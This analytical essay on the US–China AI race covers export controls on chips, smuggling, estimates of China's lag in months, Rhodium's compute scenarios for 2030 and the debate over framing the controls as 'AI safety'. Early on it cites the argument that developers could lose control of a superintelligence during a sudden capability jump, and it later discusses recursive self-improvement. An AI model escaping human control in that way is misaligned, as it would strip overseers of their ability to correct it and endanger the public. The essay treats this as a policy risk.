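Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would be dangerous even if the US avoided a war. They argue that AI would have to improve very suddenly to overpower a nuclear state, and that developers are most likely to lose control of it during such a jump. If developers kept control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming power over other Americans as over China, which could end American democracy.

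Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, made a similar argument in October 2024 against Amodei's plan for an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its rivals, and offer them a share of the benefits if they stopped competing. Tegmark answered that a race to build uncontrollable AI has no winner. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei also gave China good reason to worry by writing of "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

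In one of their examples, the US government's decision to build superintelligence depends on how likely it thinks China is to build it. Suppose the government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build if it doesn't, which it considers equally bad. It therefore builds. If it had put China's chances at 5%, waiting would have been safer. Exaggerating the danger that China is racing could therefore lead the US to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided.

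Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, in which each country should hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, and race if it expects its rival to race. In their illustration, both countries score 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these scores, holding back is better as long as the chance that the rival will also hold back is above one in nine. Talk of a race is dangerous because it makes each government think that chance is lower.

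The scores are invented, however, and the result depends heavily on the score for racing alone and winning. If that score were 9 instead of 2, holding back would make sense for a country only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If it were above 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, which is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust wouldn't help. Aschenbrenner thinks an American victory would be good for the free world, while Katzke and Futerman expect a winner to face war, loss of control or the end of its democracy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

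Rendall and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the war argument. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it's hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over data centres it considers harmless. The argument also doesn't apply to people who expect AI to shift military power only gradually, since they could support a lead without expecting it to provoke a desperate attack.

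### Should anyone call export controls AI safety?

If race talk and chip controls are separate, supporters of the controls could perhaps keep them and drop the rhetoric. But Zilan Qian, who writes about AI policy in China, thinks even calling the controls "AI safety" harms the cause of AI safety in China and elsewhere. In a post titled "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'", she described American researchers who told Chinese nationals about their work on the controls and assumed they would approve.

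A published reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, accepts her complaint about the researchers' behaviour but not her conclusion. It argues that the controls are safety work because catastrophe is less likely when fewer actors have powerful AI. But the controls also benefit those with chips at the expense of those without. People in both countries may agree that it is safer for fewer actors to have powerful AI but disagree about which ones, and Americans shouldn't expect Chinese researchers to help.

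The reply suggests that some organisations work on controls while separate ones talk to China. It also concedes that holding back Chinese models hampers those talks without a clear safety benefit, because it considers today's models well below the dangerous level. It favours blocking chip sales to China but letting Chinese companies rent plenty of compute under monitoring. The US did nearly the opposite in 2026, approving some chip sales in January and restricting remote access in November.

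In his September essay, Amodei called for both worldwide pacing and tighter chip controls, which unintentionally tested Qian's argument. Stan reported that China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological ...". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted to restrict China now and have its cooperation later. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. She had already written in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (2026) that Americans increasingly saw the competition as a matter of national security rather than innovation.

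This is roughly what Zilan Qian would have predicted, since the chip controls gave Chinese officials an easy reason to dismiss the safety proposal. But they might have rejected it anyway. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told reporters that China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and won't risk it after years of narrowing the gap with the best American models.

Other events support the reply. In the week after Amodei's essay, China published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework, which addresses autonomous agents, cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement. The researcher Gabriel Wagner saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government, The News International reported. The steps towards an incident hotline followed later that month, while the chip controls were still in place. Chinese institutions had founded a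 counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes in February 2025, more than two years after the first controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

Export controls haven't ended Chinese safety work or official contact. They may still have limited both, and nobody can observe how far talks would have gone without them. Foreigners can also read too much into Chinese safety initiatives. The Chinese word for "safety" also means "security", and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against assuming that a Chinese pledge on "AI safety" refers to the risks that worry Western researchers. It cites a December 2024 pledge by companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei as a case of "imagined convergence".

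### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the controls say the United States and China would still be competing for markets and military power if Americans stopped talking about a race. In 2017 China's government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and American fears of losing a race to China grew largely out of that plan.

The defenders' strongest point is that China could overtake a country that has stopped without racing itself. Its developers might reach dangerous capabilities by steadily improving commercial products, even if no one in Beijing ordered a rush to build AGI. Evidence about China's intentions therefore can't show that a unilateral slowdown would be safe.

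But most of these critics aren't asking the US to stop alone. Katzke and Futerman want an agreement that each country can verify, and Rendall and colleagues want the US to improve safety at home while seeking joint research with China. The defenders' point is also a poor argument against modest safety rules. If testing a model takes a few weeks, a US lead of several months leaves enough time for it.

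The critics can't blame all the haste on talk about China, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also compete with one another for customers, investors and researchers. They would have strong reasons to hurry even if no Chinese company were close to matching them.

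## How far behind China is and what the controls change

Whether American companies can slow down for safety depends partly on how close their Chinese rivals are. In 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in a *Foreign Affairs* article, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, that the rivals weren't close at all. They were responding to people such as Sam Altman, who had just warned the Senate that regulation might let China make faster progress.

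Chinese AI researchers told Toner and her co-authors that China's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. Some famous Chinese models were also less impressive than they looked. WuDao 2.0 made headlines for having ten times as many parameters (the numbers inside a model that determine its output) as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it combined several models, which inflated the count.

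Toner and her co-authors expected a shortage of chips to hold China back. They found 17 Chinese language models that used Nvidia chips and only three that used Chinese ones. Censorship was a further burden. One Chinese chief executive joked that his country's models weren't allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Toner and her co-authors also compared China to a cyclist riding in the slipstream of faster ones, who would slow down if the leaders did.

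The article therefore concluded that fears of regulation ending US leadership in AI were overblown, according to a summary by CSET, the Georgetown centre where Toner works. It treated the shortage of chips as one of China's handicaps and didn't oppose chip controls. It also noted that Chinese researchers could still legally rent chips from Amazon or Microsoft.

Toner has since become CSET's interim executive director. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), she said the US and China had no dialogue on avoiding a race to superintelligence because they didn't agree on what the problem was. She also recalled asking the Biden administration whether it had the information to enforce its planned limits on investment in China, because policies made in ignorance tend to backfire. That is a reason to check how chip controls work in practice, but she wasn't taking a position for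 or against them.

### The gap in 2026

The estimate that China is two or three years behind is out of date, and was probably too high even in 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, and never by more than 14. Censorship evidently didn't prevent Chinese companies from building strong models.

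The US government makes its own measurements through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. It used a method from exam scoring that gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, chosen to fit the record of which models solved which tasks. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

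OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. With that gap, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI matched DeepSeek's model to an American model at the same level, GPT-5, which was eight months old.

DeepSeek's own test results suggested a lag of only two months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On three school mathematics competitions, DeepSeek V4 Pro was at most three percentage points behind GPT-5.5. On a private CAISI test, in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. Developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, so the private test is probably the better guide.

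By the summer China had moved closer to the US. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, matched the overall abilities of GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. In cybersecurity it matched an American model that was four months old.

The most recent figure is for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that when the best of these, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November, it was 64 days behind the best publicly available American model. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Any estimate of the lag therefore depends on when one measures it and, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, on whether one compares individual releases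 or trend lines.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage difference in test scores instead. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. These figures can't be converted into months, because once the leading models get nearly everything right on a test, the percentage gap shrinks even if the trailing models still need just as long to catch up.

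Most of these measurements show China two to eight months behind, and the gap was probably smaller at the end of 2026 than at the beginning. But the measurements compare models that outsiders can use. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true American lead could be longer.

### What safety rules would cost

If China is only months behind, Toner and her co-authors can no longer reassure people by pointing to a lag of several years. Scott Alexander's 2025 defence of regulation relies instead on what safety rules cost. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he examined the safety bills then under debate, chiefly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They would require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their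 models could help with mass-casualty attacks.

Alexander estimated that the testing might cost a company $25 million, about 0.1% of the $25 billion or more it would take to train OpenAI's next major model. People at AI companies told him to multiply that by ten to allow for staff, complexity and delay, which brings it to 1%. He added another 1% for likely future requirements, such as outside audits and technology that reports a chip's location. He estimated that the US had ten times as much compute as China, so under these rules it could still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's biggest.

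Selling chips to China would make far more difference. Alexander relied on projections by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. With exports banned and no smuggling, IFP expected the US to add 31 times as much as China. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a chip it had designed for that market, the US would add less than four times as much. Alexander found it strange that some opponents of safety rules said they wanted to beat China but also favoured selling it chips.

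Alexander's comparison holds up well for the bills he discussed but is weaker as an argument about time. He equates ten times the compute with a lead of one to two years. If equal percentage changes in compute always correspond to equal amounts of time, a 2% cost would set the US back by three to six days. A rule that made companies halt research for two months would cause a delay at least ten times as long, whatever its financial cost. His calculation therefore doesn't cover the slowdown of a year or two that Amodei proposed in 2026. Alexander did acknowledge that much stricter rules might one day make competition with China a relevant objection, and pointed out that most people who want a pause want China to pause too.

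### Do the controls cause the gap?

Chinese developers need American chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia. It also says US controls on chip-making equipment make it more expensive for China to produce its own chips on the scale that leading models require.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, generously assumes that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will increase production fivefold between 2025 and 2027. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia is growing faster and its chips are improving.

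But the controls can't explain the whole gap. China was already behind when they began in October 2022, and it has narrowed the gap since, even as the US tightened the controls. This doesn't prove that the controls failed, because Chinese companies might have caught up by now if they'd had unlimited access to Nvidia's chips.

Some restricted chips have also reached China despite the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up there. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be roughly 750,000 to a million chips.

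Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so the gap suggests that goods pass through other countries. The same customs category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged about $400,000 each, which suggests that many contained AI chips. SemiAnalysis values the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. Customs data can't be used to identify the chips or their final users, so this evidence supports the claim of large-scale smuggling better than it supports any exact number.

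Chinese companies can also get around the controls by accessing chips remotely, and the November 2026 rule only partly prevents this. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the US and use it from abroad.

Chinese developers can also make up for scarce chips by distilling American models. In a LessWrong post, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the US through smuggling, distillation and espionage. They think the important question is how large the gap would become if American companies slowed down. If most Chinese progress comes from the US, China would slow down too. If most is homegrown, China would catch up. Nobody has measured the two shares. Some American companies also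 build products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

In November 2026 American officials and companies moved against smuggling, remote access and distillation. Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, forecasts that the American lead will grow from between three and six months to nine months as a result. 2027 should be a better test of the controls than any earlier year, because Chinese companies will have fewer ways round them.

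### Do the controls backfire?

Critics also argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long made this case, and *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) reports on research that reached a similar conclusion. If the critics are right, the US is giving up sales and influence now for an advantage that will disappear.

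Alexander thinks China would pursue its own chips with or without export controls. Its leaders want independence from foreign technology, and they can buy American chips while they continue to fund Chinese ones. China's delays to H200 imports in 2026 support his view, since they suggest that the government wants independence even when it can buy American chips.

Still, strict controls could speed up China's effort to make its own chips, which was already under way. They give Chinese companies a reason to buy Huawei chips that they would otherwise avoid, and those sales pay for better factories. The controls on chip-making equipment work against this, so it isn't obvious whether the policy as a whole helps or hinders Chinese chipmakers.

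Another version of the argument holds that scarcity makes Chinese researchers more efficient. Alexander replies that researchers in both countries are already trying as hard as they can, and that Chinese models don't use compute more efficiently. He also says that people who make this argument never welcome very strict safety rules, though by their reasoning such rules would strengthen American companies in the same way.

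### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

The research firm Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) estimates how much the policy could change the balance of compute. It compares all the AI compute installed in the US with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

In one scenario, President Trump makes deals with China and lets its companies rent American chips through large US cloud providers. In the other, the US strictly enforces its rules on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Strict enforcement would raise the American advantage in 2027 from six times China's compute to 12 times. The figures for 2030 depend on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

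| US compute as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, slow Chinese chip growth | 2030, fast Chinese chip growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deal-making | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |
| Strict enforcement divided by deal-making | 1.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

The last row, calculated from Rhodium Group's figures, shows how much strict enforcement adds to the American advantage. In 2027, strict enforcement makes that advantage 1.7 times as large as deal-making would. By 2030, this effect doubles if Chinese chip production grows slowly and stays about the same if production grows fast. In the fast case, the advantage itself shrinks from 12 to 5, but it would also shrink under deal-making.

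These numbers also help assess the worry that the controls will backfire. Suppose the critics are completely right, so that strict enforcement guarantees fast growth in Chinese production and deal-making guarantees slow growth. The US would then have five times China's compute in 2030 under either policy, but strict enforcement would give it a larger advantage until then. Deal-making is better only if the controls push Chinese production beyond Rhodium's fast case, if the damage comes after 2030, or if the deals bring something else of value, such as limits on AI.

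Rhodium calls China's chip expansion the "dominant variable" towards the end of the strict scenario. But the US can influence that expansion too, through its controls on chip-making equipment, so the scenarios don't imply that American policy stops mattering after 2027.

The US lead in capability is smaller than its advantage in compute would suggest. By Alexander's rule of thumb, a tenfold advantage in compute should have put the US one to two years ahead in 2025, but Epoch AI put the average lead at seven months. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Rhodium report, describes the rich democracies as dominant in chips and cloud computing but only level with China in AI models. China's copying of American models probably explains part of the difference. American compute is also divided among several competing companies, which use much of it to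 serve customers, so the national total is a poor guide to how much goes into any single model. If China can keep copying American models, doubling the compute ratio may add much less to the US lead than the year or two that some safety advocates hope for.

### Do the controls need short timelines?

Some people think chip controls are worthwhile only if timelines are short, meaning that AGI or superintelligence will arrive soon. The US would then reach the critical period while China was still short of chips. If AGI takes until the late 2030s, China may have built its own chip industry by then, and the US will have lost money and goodwill for nothing. Rhodium Group attributes the short-timelines part of this argument to Anthropic and many China hawks, who it says see a limited window in which to use the compute advantage before AI can build its own successors.

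Very short timelines would weaken the case for new controls. Chips that have already reached China will keep working for years, and the remote access rule took effect only in November 2026. If the critical period comes in early 2027, strict enforcement will have had little time to make a difference. Rhodium's figures suggest that controls could help most a few years from now, if Chinese production grows slowly.

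The effect of the controls also depends on how many chips a leading model needs. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips and that a leading model might need millions by 2030. A country that can smuggle enough chips for one generation of models may not be able to smuggle enough for the next. But developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability, so even strict controls would only delay China in reaching any particular dangerous level.

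Expectations about recursive self-improvement matter more than the date alone. If AI takes over most AI research, the country with more compute can run more automated researchers, and a large compute advantage could become a rapidly growing lead in capability. If progress stays gradual, the same advantage may keep producing a lead of only a few months.

The evidence for short timelines is mixed. In September, JS Denain of Epoch AI told Lambert (*Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, 2026) that nothing OpenAI and Anthropic had published was very strong evidence of imminent self-sustaining acceleration. By December, tilmanr and Schaeffer thought newer findings pointed to shorter timelines. In her 2025 interview, Toner expected AI to remain "jagged", excellent at some tasks and poor at others, which would make a sudden takeoff less likely and give governments time to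 adapt. If Toner is right, the controls would have to hold for many years, and their value would depend mostly on how well the US and its allies could limit China's ability to make chips.
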